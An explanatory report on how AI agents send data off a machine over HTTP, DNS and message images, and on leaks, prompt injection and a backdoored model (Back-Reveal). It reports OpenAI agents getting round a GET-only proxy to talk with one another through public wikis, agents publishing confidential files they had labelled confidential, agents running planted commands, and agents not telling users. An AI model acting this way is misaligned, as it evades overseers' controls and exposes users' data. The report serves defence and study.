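# How AI agents send data out over HTTP, and why it cannot be recalled

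## How an agent sends data with an HTTP request

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model writes text. A surrounding program, which engineers usually call the harness, carries out any commands or tool calls in that text and adds the results to what the model reads next. The loop continues until the model writes a final answer or the harness stops it.

Agents do much of their work over HTTP, the Hypertext Transfer Protocol, which browsers and many other programs use to exchange data with servers. An agent that can run commands on a networked machine can also send data off that machine, often with a single line of text. An outbound request is a message that a program on the agent's machine sends to a server elsewhere. Egress is any data leaving a machine or network, whether or not anyone permitted it. Most egress is ordinary and wanted, but the same few steps can send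 a test summary to a colleague or a password file to a stranger. In both cases, the sender cannot control the copy that arrives.

### From the model's text to the server's response

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to run a project's tests and "post the test results to the team channel". The harness starts the test program and gives the model its output, perhaps several hundred lines that end in a count of passes and failures. The project's notes contain the address of a webhook, a web address that accepts data from other programs, and this one leads to the team's chat channel. So the model writes a one-line summary and a command to send it:

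```
curl -X POST \
  -H 'Content-Type: application/json' \
  -d '{"text":"Tests finished: 212 passed, 3 failed."}' \
  https://hooks.example.com/services/T000/B000/SECRET
```

The command-line program curl transfers data to and from servers. Here `-H` adds a header, `-d` supplies the data, and the last line is the destination. `SECRET` stands in for a long random string. The data is in JSON, a plain-text format for structured information.

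At this point the command is still text, and nothing has gone to the chat service. The harness passes the command to the shell, the program that runs typed commands, and the shell starts curl. Unless the harness has a rule to stop and ask a person, nobody reads the command before it runs.

The next steps follow the order in curl's *Networking simplified*. First, curl asks a DNS server for the numerical address of the host name in the command. The server works as a very large lookup table from names to addresses. Once curl has one or more addresses, it opens a connection to port 443, the default for encrypted HTTP. Several connection attempts can overlap, and curl keeps the first that succeeds and drops the others, as daniel.haxx.se's *chart* (2025) shows.

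The two machines then perform a TLS handshake, in which they agree on encryption and the server presents a certificate. If the handshake fails, curl stops. *HTTP Semantics*, a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that standardises HTTP, requires the client to check that the certificate matches the host name it meant to reach. The secured connection keeps outsiders from reading or altering the message in transit, but it doesn't show that the server's owner ought to have the data, because a thief can get a valid certificate for his own server.

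With the connection secured, curl sends the request. In the text form of HTTP/1.1 it looks like this:

```
POST /services/T000/B000/SECRET HTTP/1.1
Host: hooks.example.com
User-Agent: curl/8.5.0
Accept: */*
Content-Type: application/json
Content-Length: 48

{"text":"Tests finished: 212 passed, 3 failed."}
```

The server puts the message in the channel and responds. On Slack, a workplace chat service, a successful post usually returns status code 200 and the word "ok", according to Slack's *Sending messages using incoming webhooks*. Then curl prints the response, the harness appends it to the model's text, and the model generates a message saying that it has posted the results. The exchange typically takes less than a second. The model gets its next turn after the command finishes, so it can't detect a mistake until the server already has the data.

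### Which parts of a request carry data

An HTTP request consists of a request line, headers and, optionally, a body. The sender can put text of its choosing in each part. For example, the small POST request in curl's *HTTP basics* has a five-byte body, "hello".

The request line contains a method and the path from the web address. GET requests a resource from the server, while POST sends the server data to process. The IETF lists posting a message to a bulletin board or mailing list as one of POST's standard uses. A GET request can also send data, because the address can hold text in its path or in the query that follows a question mark. The IETF recommends that all software support addresses of at least 8,000 bytes. It advises against putting sensitive information in an address, because many servers and proxies log addresses or display them where third parties may see them.

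Each header has a name and a value. In the example, `Host` identifies the server and `User-Agent` identifies the sending program. An `Authorization` header carries a credential, meaning a password, key or token that gives access to a system. A program can also add headers that no standard mentions, and the IETF requires proxies to forward headers they do not recognise unless an operator has configured them otherwise.

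The body is where large amounts normally go, and an attached file travels inside it. If the developer also wants the full report on an internal results server, the agent can upload it:

```
curl -F report=@test-report.html https://results.example.com/upload
```

The `-F` option imitates a web form with a file field, and the `@` makes curl read the file from disk. curl's *Multipart formposts* shows that the body is a series of parts separated by a boundary line of random characters. Each part starts with headers that give the field name and the file name, and the file's contents follow unencoded.

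Someone reviewing an agent's commands can see everything the chat message sends by reading the command. The upload command contains only a file name, so the reviewer has to open the file to see what will be sent. JSON messages can also come from a file, since the `--json` option described in curl's *JSON* accepts either a string or a file. curl doesn't inspect what it sends, even to check whether the JSON is valid. If the test program printed a database password into the report, curl would send the password with it.

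A third form of upload, `-T`, uses the PUT method, which stores a complete file at a given address. curl's *Uploads* describes it as the least used of the three on today's web, and many servers have it switched off. The sender can use only the forms that the server's operators built it to handle.

### The same request from wget and Python

The program wget exists mainly to download things, but it can send them as well. In GNU's *Wget 1.25.0*, the manual, an example uses `--post-data` to log in to a website before fetching pages from it. The chat message needs one more option, for the content type:

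```
wget --header='Content-Type: application/json' \
  --post-data='{"text":"Tests finished: 212 passed, 3 failed."}' \
  https://hooks.example.com/services/T000/B000/SECRET
```

The wget option `--post-file` sends the contents of a file. AJ (2020), answering a question on a GNU mailing list, explained it as shorthand for choosing the POST method and naming a file as the body. Wget cannot produce the multipart form that `-F` does, so the results server in the example, which expects a form, would probably reject a report from wget. A server that takes a raw body would accept it.

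Python needs no extra software, because its standard library includes an HTTP client:

```
import json, urllib.request

body = json.dumps({"text": "Tests finished: 212 passed, 3 failed."}).encode()
request = urllib.request.Request(
    "https://hooks.example.com/services/T000/B000/SECRET",
    data=body,
    headers={"Content-Type": "application/json"})
urllib.request.urlopen(request)
```

All three versions post the same sentence to the same channel. Slack tells developers they can replace curl with any HTTP library, as long as they structure the request the same way. A company's egress policy therefore has to cover requests and destinations, because a policy about curl would cover only one of the very many programs that can send these requests.

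### Webhooks

Someone has to create a webhook before anything can post to it. On Slack, a user registers an app, turns on incoming webhooks, picks a channel and authorises the app. Slack then generates an address specific to that user and channel. The user can pick a private channel only if they are already in it. An app distributed to other companies can get an address during installation, when the new user grants it permissions. Whoever posts to the address cannot change the channel or the name the message appears under.

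Most webhooks of this kind require no login, because the sender is usually a script running unattended, for example on a build server, with nobody there to type a password. The random string in the address authorizes the request instead, which makes the whole address a credential. Mattermost, which makes a chat server that companies can run themselves, tells users to keep the address secret because anyone who has it can post. Slack gives a similar warning and searches for leaked addresses so it can cancel them. An agent that finds a webhook address in a configuration file can use it without any other credential.

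The secret keeps unwanted messages out of the channel but does not protect the data sent there. Someone who wants to collect other people's data can create a webhook in their own Slack workspace, and its address will accept posts from any machine that has it. The sender gets back only a short confirmation and cannot delete a message through the webhook that posted it.

The words "incoming" and "outgoing" are from the service's point of view. An incoming webhook brings data into the chat service, so an agent that posts to one is making an outbound request from its own machine. An outgoing webhook is a setting that makes a service send data elsewhere whenever some event occurs. A code-hosting site can post a notice to an address each time a developer pushes a change, and an issue tracker can do the same when somebody edits a ticket. An agent needs a separate command for every post to an incoming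 webhook, and someone could in principle inspect each one. With an outgoing webhook, the agent changes the settings once and the service then keeps sending data from its own servers, where nobody watching the agent's machine will see it.

### Webhooks in MITRE ATT&CK

Security teams have known about this route for some time. They use "leak" for any egress that reaches someone not entitled to the data, and "exfiltration" for a leak that someone deliberately causes to obtain the data. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The catalogue has had a separate entry for webhooks, T1567.004, since July 2023, in *Exfiltration Over Web Service* (2023). Neighbouring entries cover cloud storage and sites where developers share snippets of text.

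The webhook entry describes two methods, which match the two directions above. An attacker can link a victim's online service to his own environment, so that the service repeatedly and automatically sends him emails, chat messages and other data. He can also gather the data first and post it by hand to a webhook address, which is technically the same act as posting the test results.

MITRE gives two reasons why webhooks suit attackers. The connection usually runs over HTTPS, so encryption hides the stolen data in transit. And if the webhook belongs to a popular collaboration service, the traffic blends in with the organisation's normal use of that service. The parent entry, MITRE's *Exfiltration Over Web Service* (2020), adds that machines on the network probably communicate with such services before any break-in, and that firewall rules may already allow this traffic.

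MITRE wrote this guidance with human attackers and their tools in mind, and parts of it don't apply well to agents. The only countermeasure it lists is data loss prevention, software that looks for sensitive material in outgoing data. MITRE describes this software as blocking uploads through web browsers, but an agent that runs curl doesn't use a browser. The detection advice fits agents better, since it covers curl, wget and custom scripts. MITRE advises defenders to look for encoded or bulk data going to a webhook, especially when the same chain of events includes reading or compressing files. But an agent doing legitimate work, such as posting a test summary, also reads a file and then runs curl against a webhook. The volume of data will often differ, and the webhook's owner may too, but the sequence of events is much the same, so a defender who raised an alarm at every such sequence would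 get many false alarms.

### What it would cost to cut off outbound requests

The blunt remedy is to give the agent no network access. This works well for some jobs. For example, an agent can repair a single function offline if the project's libraries are already installed.

Software work in general depends on the network far more than that. A command to install a package downloads it from a public registry, and a single package can bring in dozens of others, each with its own requests. Programs call APIs, the interfaces through which one program requests data or a service from another, and testing those programs often means making the calls. Agents also read online documentation, because a library may have changed since the model's training ended. In many products the model runs on the provider's servers, so the harness sends a request at every turn of the loop, and the request body contains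 the files the agent has read. Disconnecting the machine that runs such a harness from the network stops the agent. A team can reduce its dependence on the network by keeping copies of packages and manuals on an internal server, though it then has to maintain them. Some tasks, such as posting results to a chat service, cannot be done offline.

Reading from the network carries its own risk because it exposes an agent to text written by strangers. A documentation page or package description can contain a prompt injection, which is text placed there that the agent reads and then follows as an instruction. An agent that reads such text and can also send requests is at greater risk than one that can do only one of the two.

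The usual way to give an agent partial access is to restrict what its programs can reach. A sandbox is an environment that limits which files and networks are available to a program inside it. An allowlist is a list of permitted destinations, and all others are refused. An egress proxy is a server that all outbound requests must pass through. It can refuse requests, typically by checking their destinations against an allowlist. With these in place, the agent can install its packages and post its summary, but a request to an unknown server fails. The protection depends on how precisely the rules distinguish between destinations. For example, ordinary Slack webhooks all share a host name, so a rule that permits the host for the team channel also permits posts to every other company's workspace, unless the proxy also checks the rest of the address.

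## Why fetching a page also sends data

Besides restricting destinations, a team can restrict the kinds of request an agent makes. The egress proxy allows GET requests and refuses POST, PUT and the other methods that submit data. This is meant to let the agent read documentation and search results without sending data out. OpenAI appears to have relied on a rule like this for some of its agents, and in May and June 2026 the rule failed on a large scale.

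### What the HTTP standard means by "safe"

The HTTP standard calls a method "safe" if its meaning is essentially read-only. Under this definition, as restated in Infusionsoft's developer guide *HTTP Methods*, the client does not request or expect any change on the server. GET is safe in this sense, while POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE are not. Reasonable use of a safe method should also cause no harm and put no unusual burden on the server. This lets browsers fetch pages before anybody has clicked on a link without risking damage, according to Mozilla's *Safe (HTTP Methods)*.

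The definition covers what the client asks for, but whoever wrote the server's software decides what the server does in response. The HTTP/1.0 standard of 1996, reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Safe Methods*, described it as a "convention" that GET should only retrieve things, and stated that nobody can ensure that servers follow it. The current standard gives the example of web-based editing software, which often puts commands such as "delete" into the query part of an address. It requires the site's owner to disable such a command when it arrives by GET. But a company that runs an agent can't make other websites' owners comply, and it usually doesn't know which of them do.

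Method names are also unreliable because some POST requests only read data. Developers often use POST for searches that are too long to fit in an address, so a proxy that refuses POST also blocks some reading. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke et al., 2026) points out that an observer can't recognise such a search as harmless without knowing the particular server. The standard, published in June 2026, adds a QUERY method, which counts as safe but carries its input in the body, as POST does. For people who control egress, this means that a request can be officially read-only and still have room for an entire file.

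### The wiki incident

On 4 September 2026, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published a report on AI agents that had been writing to public wikis. Their main discovery was on DseWiki, a German site for programmers. It had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

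The software developer Simon Willison (2026) summarised the report's timeline in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. On 11 May agents posted test links on a practice page of another wiki, UseModWiki. On 24 May they began leaving lists of links on DseWiki, and on 2 June a human moderator noticed the spam and cleaned it up. Two weeks later activity rose sharply, to about 13,000 edits in roughly a week. It dropped to zero on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI stopped the agents, then resumed briefly on 1 and 2 July.

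Published totals differ somewhat. Reuters reports more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a figure repeated in Outlook Business' *OpenAI agents allegedly hijacked a German programming wiki in May*. TechSpot's *Researchers uncovered AI agents that hijacked a German wiki* describes a data set of 14,666 edits on 4,584 pages under 3,103 agent names, plus about 18,000 posts that the researchers reconstructed. SiliconANGLE gives roughly 17,000 posts. Some totals count edits and others count posts, and they don't all cover the same wikis, which probably explains most of the gap.

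The researchers believe the agents were doing timed exercises in finding information on the web. Judging by their messages, the agents left answers for one another so they could finish in time. Although they were only supposed to read, they used the wiki as a message board. One agent wrote to a page with a GET request, and other agents read the page with GET requests of their own.

As Willison reconstructs it, the wikis ran UseMod or a program descended from it, written in Perl more than 20 years ago. When a person edits a page, the browser normally sends the new text as a form, by POST. However, UseMod uses a Perl module that puts form fields and address parameters into the same collection. When the wiki program looks up a field, the module returns the value without indicating whether it came from the form or the address. Fetching an address with the right parameters therefore has the same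 effect as submitting a completed form.

UseMod's design was common in its day. PHP offers developers a similar combined collection, and Django, a popular Python framework, did not fully remove its own until 2015. A good deal of software like this may still be on the public web, much of it on sites that nobody maintains.

Willison infers from messages the agents posted that OpenAI's proxy blocked all requests other than GET, except to a short list of domains. He calls the assumption behind this rule "quite naïve". The same messages describe a separate way to get POST requests through, but blocking POST more thoroughly would not have protected the wikis, because the edits to them didn't require POST.

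Under the HTTP/1.0 standard, a client is not to blame for the side effects of a safe method, because it didn't request them. This covers a browser that fetches a page in advance and accidentally triggers a deletion. But an agent that picks an address because fetching it will change a page has requested that change, whatever the request's method. So the proxy was checking a method that the agent's own software had set, and that was correct under HTTP's rules.

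None of this took rare knowledge. After the July attack in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the researchers looked for other agents on the open web. They asked Kimi K3, a publicly available language model, what kinds of software might accept writes by GET. Its answer included forums, bulletin boards and early wikis, and when they asked for specific programs, UseModWiki was second on its list of wikis. A model inside an agent could presumably have produced the same list. It is harder to explain how thousands of agent names ended up on one obscure German site. Willison suggests that training may have reinforced the choice of site, so that later agents had already learned where to look, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

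The researchers had only the text that the agents left on the wiki. In Engadget's *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum*, they say the models' reasoning would likely reveal much more about motives and strategy. The attribution to OpenAI is firmer. Anybody could have typed the names some agents used, such as "OpenAIResearcher", but OpenAI acknowledged the incident on 5 September. In its statement, printed in full in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI refers to an episode "where our agents wrote to several internet sites" and explains that it had considered this similar to misbehaviour it had already published. The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026) notes that Reuters had reported that OpenAI officials knew about the incident weeks earlier. On 16 September,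 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months.

More sites turned up within days. Reuters described traces on a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher set up in 2008, on two Polish tech workers' personal sites, and on a hobbyist site about text-editing software. By 10 September, volunteers had counted at least 14 sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of these finds consist of a handful of posts, and much of the evidence lacks independent confirmation. In *Import AI 472*, Jack Clark (2026) expects agents to find more such channels on their own as they become more capable. Two incidents are weak evidence for that forecast, though the growing list of sites is consistent with it.

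The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its own systems. Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026) reports that the foundation found edits it believes came from OpenAI agents. Nearly all were tests in practice areas that ordinary readers don't see. A few targeted the settings of a citation tool, and the foundation thinks the agents meant to make the tool fetch data from other sites for them. Agents also tried this with a public note-taking service, without success. If it had worked, a proxy on OpenAI's side would have recorded the visit to Wikimedia but not the site that Wikimedia's server contacted next.

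Requests that only read data can also affect the service that receives them. OpenAI's agents made millions of automated requests to Wikimedia's public interfaces and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service. This traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of the query service in May.

### How much an address can carry

Even if every server followed the convention and never changed a page in response to a GET, the agent would still send data, because the server has to receive the address in order to answer. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how an attacker who runs a website can exploit this. He tries to make an agent request an address on his site with something private in its query, such as an email address or the title of a document, and then reads it in his log. The page doesn't have to exist, because the server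 receives the data even if it answers "not found".

This also happens without an attacker. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT generated links* gives the example of a user who asks where to buy a car nearby. ChatGPT knows that the user lives in London, so it offers a link to a car search with "London" in the address. Including the location makes the link useful, but anyone who opens it sends that location to the car site. Similarly, when a coding agent pastes an error message into a search engine, it may send the search company the name of an internal server or a customer.

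The IETF recommends that software handle addresses of at least 8,000 bytes, which is enough to send about a thousand words of English. An address can use 66 different characters without special encoding, so each freely chosen character carries about six bits, and an 8,000-byte address can carry around 48,000 bits.

One way to limit this is to let the agent open only addresses on a fixed list instead of composing its own. This helps a great deal, but the agent still chooses which address to open. If the list has N addresses, and whoever reads the server's log knows the list, one choice conveys up to log₂ N bits. Each bit answers one yes-or-no question, which can halve the number of possibilities. Narrowing 1,024 addresses to one takes ten halvings, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so a choice among them conveys up to 10 bits. The log's reader learns less, on average, if some addresses were much more likely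 than others from the start.

Ten bits is tiny next to 48,000, but a fixed list protects documents much better than it protects passwords. A 3,000-byte document contains 24,000 bits, so sending it this way would take 2,400 fetches (fewer with compression), and somebody might well notice. But two fetches convey 20 bits, which is enough for any six-digit login code, and 13 fetches are enough for a 128-bit encryption key.

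If the list has only one address, the choice of address conveys nothing, because log₂ 1 is zero. The server can still log when the page was fetched and from which network address, and the headers usually identify the program. If the agent can choose whether to fetch the page, that choice can also answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a certain file exists on the machine. For a fetch to convey nothing at all, it would have to happen on a schedule that the agent can't influence.

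### ShadowLeak and OpenAI's rules for links

OpenAI has revised its defence against this problem several times. The history starts in 2025 with Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that searches the web at length and writes a report. Users could connect it to their Gmail, and the security company Radware found that a single email could then make the agent leak the contents of the inbox.

Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack in which the attacker sends the victim an email with a prompt injection hidden in its formatting, for example as white text on a white background. When the victim later asks the agent to do research in the inbox, the agent reads this email along with the others and follows the hidden instructions. It opens a URL that points to the attacker's server and includes private data from the inbox. The victim doesn't click on anything and sees no sign of the request.

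Earlier attacks of this type relied on the victim's app to display an image from the attacker's server, so the request came from the victim's device. In ShadowLeak, the request came from OpenAI's cloud, where the victim's employer has no firewall and keeps no logs. Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025 and OpenAI patched it in early August, according to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025).

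OpenAI then adopted the rule that its agent may open addresses only as given, without adding anything to them. This was a reasonable defense because an attacker writes his email before he has seen the inbox, so no complete address in the email can contain the data he wants. Later research found that data could still get out. Probably no rule of this form can prevent every leak, because an attacker can supply many addresses, and the agent's choice among them still conveys some information.

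In January 2026 OpenAI described a different test. The company runs a crawler, a program that visits public web pages much as a search engine does and records the addresses it finds. The crawler has no access to users' conversations or accounts. When an agent is about to fetch an address automatically, the system looks for that exact address in the crawler's index. If it is there, the agent can load the page. Otherwise, the system either directs the agent to another site or shows the user a warning and waits for a decision.

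The test works because an address that contains a user's private data is unlikely to have appeared on the public web before the agent composed it. The crawler therefore has to be independent of users. If the index included addresses from conversations, a leaked address could pass the check the next time.

OpenAI considered the simpler option of trusting well-known sites but rejected it for two reasons. Many legitimate sites offer redirects, which forward visitors to another address, so a link can start at a trusted domain and end at an attacker's server. People also visit many less popular sites, so a strict list would produce constant warnings, which users would learn to click through without reading. Legitimate links can also fail the index check. A link to a privately shared document fails because the document is private, and some public sites ask OpenAI not to catalogue them. OpenAI asks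 the user to confirm every link to those public sites.

OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* calls the mechanism Safe Url and extends it to searches and page visits in Deep Research and to page visits in Atlas, the company's browser. In this account, the system can show the user the information it would transmit, which is more informative than a general warning about an unfamiliar link.

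OpenAI claims only that a public address is "much less likely" to contain private data, and its guarantee covers only quiet leaks of user-specific data through the address itself. That caution seems right, because an agent that picks one of N indexed addresses can still convey up to log₂ N bits. The check limits how much an agent can leak this way but doesn't prevent it entirely. In principle, the check is clearly better than the earlier rule, because attackers can no longer decide by themselves which addresses count as given. How much better it is in practice is hard to judge from outside, since the January post gives no figures for how many leaks the check stops or how many harmless links it holds up.

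### Name lookups and message images

All these rules check a web page's address before an agent fetches it. Data can also leave in the name lookup that comes before any HTTP request. When curl looks up a host name, the DNS server it queries often doesn't have the answer and sends the full name to the server responsible for that domain, which the domain's owner controls. The owner can set that server to accept any name ending in the domain, so the sender can choose the text in front of it, within a limit of about 250 characters for the whole name. The text arrives even if the lookup returns an error and no web request follows.

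Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a flaw that made this possible, listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-55284. Claude Code normally asks the user before running a command, except for commands on a list it treats as harmless. According to the official advisory, that list was too broad. An attacker who got their own text into the model's input could make it read a file and send the contents over the network without the user's confirmation. The list included network diagnostic tools that look up names. A lookup request can carry data, just as a GET request can, but the tools were probably listed because a lookup seems only to retrieve information. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.4.

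Images in messages cause a different problem, because the agent's machine never makes the request that leaks the data. An email or chat message can include an image by giving its address, and many programs fetch the image as soon as someone opens the message. Suppose an agent sends a message only to its own user, with an image address that points to an attacker's server and contains private data. When the user opens the message, the mail program requests the image and sends the data to the attacker. A company might reasonably let agents send messages to their own users without approval, because the recipient seems about as safe as possible.

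A case of this kind came to light in May 2026 in Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's agent for office work. Opening a message that had gone only to the user's own inbox triggered a request to an outside server. An egress proxy around the agent would not have stopped the request, because the user's mail program sent it, perhaps hours after the agent had finished.

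## What makes an agent send data it should not

The routes described so far carry permitted and forbidden data equally well. At least four things can lead an agent to send data it should not. It may include confidential material in ordinary work. It may follow an instruction that a stranger planted in something it read. Somebody may have tampered with the model before the user installed it. Or the agent may work around an obstacle on its own initiative, using a route that happens to be public.

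### Egress, leak and exfiltration

Egress can also be a leak or exfiltration, depending on who receives the data and whether someone set out to obtain it. When an agent posts test results to its team's chat channel, that is ordinary egress. If the agent uses the wrong webhook address and posts the results to a customer's workspace, it is a leak. If a stranger planted text in the project that made the agent post them to the stranger's workspace, it is exfiltration.

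An egress proxy can record that data left and where it went. This log alone can't separate leaks from ordinary egress, because the difference also depends on whether contracts and company policy entitled the recipient to the data, and whether anyone was deliberately trying to obtain it.

It is especially hard to decide whether a recipient is entitled to data when the recipient is the company that runs the model. A firm that pays for a coding agent has agreed to send that company its code, but it has probably not thought about whether that includes passwords stored in a file next to the code.

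### Careless disclosure during an ordinary task

NordLayer, which sells network security to businesses, published a case of this kind in November 2026. In *'I leaked secrets'*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that in 10 sessions a coding agent read whole configuration files that held production passwords and tokens for a human-resources system. The agent sent the credentials out just by reading them, because the model ran on the provider's servers and received whatever the agent read. A harness normally resends earlier text on later turns, so a file read at the start of a session may leave the machine dozens of times.

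The article also describes a routine code review in which an assistant couldn't find its configuration file and instead read all the computer's environment variables, which are settings that the operating system passes to programs. Developers often keep passwords in them. An agent may repeat this mistake even after being corrected, because it usually starts each session with no memory of the last one, unless somebody has written the lesson into a file that it will read.

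The agent later admitted the leak, but this is weak evidence because a model can generate a confession as easily as a denial. We also can't tell from one case how often this happens. It counts as a leak only if the provider wasn't entitled to the passwords, and NordLayer has a reason to assume it wasn't because it has a product to sell.

Cyberhaven, which sells data loss prevention software, measured how often agents disclosed confidential information in a simulated company. Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026) reports that the agents had to prepare and publish a marketing report on six months of product performance. They could read internal documents with relevant information, including confidential board materials and customer data. The five models tested came from DeepSeek, Anthropic, Moonshot (Kimi K3), Alibaba (Qwen) and OpenAI (GPT-6.1),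 according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *資安研究曝 AI Agent 執勤漏洞 近九成測試恐洩露機密* (2026).

Confidential information became public in 87 of 100 runs. This happened in 57 of 60 runs with the three open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and in 30 of 40 with the other two models. In 16 of the 57 open-weight disclosures, the agent made entire confidential files public. In the other 41, it disclosed information without publishing a whole file, for example by copying a figure into the new report. Software that only recognises confidential files would miss such a figure.

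The agents often wrote during the task that the material was confidential, and published it anyway. How serious this is depends on whether they broke an explicit instruction or only failed to act on a label. 商傳媒 reports that the prompts explicitly asked for confidentiality, while Business Quarter mentions only that the documents were marked confidential.

Cyberhaven had also programmed the simulated user to answer requests for permission by telling the agent to use its own judgement. This answer can explain at most 18 of the disclosures, because in the other 69 the agent never raised the relevant material with the user. In 54 cases it published before the user had responded at all.

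An automated system classified the runs, and people reviewed 29 of them. They confirmed a disclosure in all 29 and agreed with the detailed classification in 26, so the basic count looks sound. But the 87% rate comes from one task in one invented company, and publishing was part of the assignment. Cyberhaven also had a commercial interest in the result, because earlier that month it had launched a product for controlling what agents do with data, as Help Net Security's *Cyberhaven launches Agentic Data Security to track and control AI data use* (2026) reports. Cyberhaven did not include the product in the experiment, so the results are not evidence that it would have helped.

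In Cyberhaven's own test, the agents had the board materials because their report drew on internal records. They were allowed to read the materials but not to publish them, and a restriction on which files an agent can open doesn't distinguish between the two. In Help Net Security's article on the launch, Cyberhaven's chief executive predicted that a typical company's first incident might come from an agent that followed its instructions but used data that should have been off limits to it. The part about off-limits data doesn't fit the test, because the agents were allowed to read what they later published.

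Other groups are building broader tests. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) applies contextual integrity, the idea that information should move according to the norms of the setting where people shared it. Its benchmark has 125 simulated office tasks in five kinds of information flow, such as reports to a boss or messages to staff. The confidential material includes negotiation tactics, contingency budgets and a planned acquisition, according to LeadDev. The agent has to pass on what the recipient needs and hold back the rest, so an agent that stays silent also fails. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* includes an agent that manages a blog and a code repository, where only some files are meant for the public.

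Public code offers some evidence from outside simulations. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, examined commits, which are saved sets of changes to a project. Endor Labs' *Secrets in AI generated code* quotes GitGuardian's finding that 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code leaked a secret, compared with a baseline of 1.5%. The comparison doesn't establish that AI tools caused the difference, because developers who let an agent write their commits may be less experienced, or may work on projects that use more credentials. OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026) therefore goes further than the evidence when it summarises the finding as AI tools having doubled the rate.

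### Injected instructions

The problem behind prompt injection is an old one called the confused deputy, in which someone without the authority to do something misuses a program that has it. The programmer Norm Hardy described the original case in 1988. A compiler, which translates source code into a runnable program, had permission to write to a system folder that also held the billing records. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user, who had no permission to change the billing file, gave its name, and the compiler overwrote the bills. The compiler had no way to check on whose behalf it was using its permission.

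An agent is more exposed than the compiler was, because it reads whole pages written by strangers, while the compiler accepted only a file name from its users. The model receives the user's request and the text of a web page as one stream, and it can't reliably tell which sentences carry the user's authority.

*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this works against Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two widely used code editors with built-in agents. The test system, AIShellJack, plants instructions in coding rule files, which describe a project's conventions to the agent and which developers often copy from public collections. The user's request was harmless. It asked the agent to follow these rules while refactoring the project, which means reorganising its code without changing what the code does. The researchers wrote 314 payloads, or planted instructions, based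 on 70 techniques from MITRE's catalogue of attacks, and let both editors run commands without asking for approval.

When Cursor chose the model automatically, between 66.9% and 84.1% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the project. Liu and colleagues also ran two models in both Cursor and Copilot on one project. Claude 4 Sonnet carried out 69.1% of the attacks in Cursor and 52.2% in Copilot, and Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out 76.8% and 41.1%. The software around the model evidently matters a great deal, but the study can't show which part made the difference because both products are closed.

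The widely quoted 84% figure covers attacks of every kind, including creating user accounts and changing system settings. Only nine of the 314 payloads belonged to MITRE's exfiltration category. Across five projects, these nine were used in 45 attempts, of which 25 (55.6%) succeeded. This was the lowest rate of the 11 categories, though it is based on few attempts. Attacks that searched for credentials succeeded 68.2% of the time.

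A run counted as a success if the agent executed the planted command, even if the command didn't fully achieve its purpose. When the researchers checked 339 results by hand, they found that 89.6% of the successful attacks had carried out the whole action. Two features of the set-up limit how far the numbers apply today. A user who had to approve each command might have stopped some of the attacks, although the researchers point out that many developers turn approval off. The models also date from the first half of 2025.

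ETV Bharat's *AI Agents Security Risk* (2026) describes a test of much newer agents by the American company AE Studio. Nine agents had to repair a broken pricing service. Each held a secret token and had clear instructions not to share it. The agents could visit a forum where 24 other agents offered help if they posted the token and ran an unknown script. In 181 trials, the agents posted the token 15% of the time and ran the script 24% of the time. On an ordinary forum, they posted the token in 2% of trials and never ran the script. Most of the agents didn't mention any of this to the user unless asked.

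The 84% and 15% figures are not directly comparable, because Liu and colleagues disguised their commands as project rules, while the forum openly proposed a bargain that the agents had been told to refuse. The differences between models are more informative. GPT-6.1-Sol refused in all 50 trials, and most of the leaks came from cheaper open-weight models such as DeepSeek's and GLM-5.3. Even so, a model with a true failure rate of up to about 6% could plausibly refuse 50 times in a row, and an attacker on the open web can try more than 50 times.

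Planted instructions like these are also in circulation. OX Security, a security company, surveyed more than 540,000 pieces of software and add-ons, including skills, which are reusable sets of instructions for agents. 商傳媒 reports that 44% of the skills OX Security flagged as suspicious contained instructions to send data out. This figure doesn't show how common such instructions are among all skills.

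### A tampered model

Besides using prompt injection to change what a sound model reads, an attacker can change the model itself. Zhang and Pei (2026) built such an attack, Back-Reveal, in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*. In their scenario, the attacker takes an open-weight model, trains it further on examples of a hidden behaviour, and publishes it as a specialist assistant for some profession or group. Users download it and run it as an agent on their own machines.

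The hidden behaviour starts only when a question contains certain words that are common in the model's field. In a model for people who care for Alzheimer's patients, the trigger might be the name of a common drug. The agent then looks up what it has stored about the user and sends it to the attacker's server in a request that resembles a search. It also answers the question, so the user has no obvious reason to be suspicious.

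Zhang and Pei tampered with three models that had between 7 and 20 billion parameters. The trigger worked in more than 94% of cases in every configuration. Scores on a standard conversation test fell by less than 1%, and harmless questions set off the behaviour in at most about 1% of cases. A buyer who tried the model on typical questions would be unlikely to notice the tampering.

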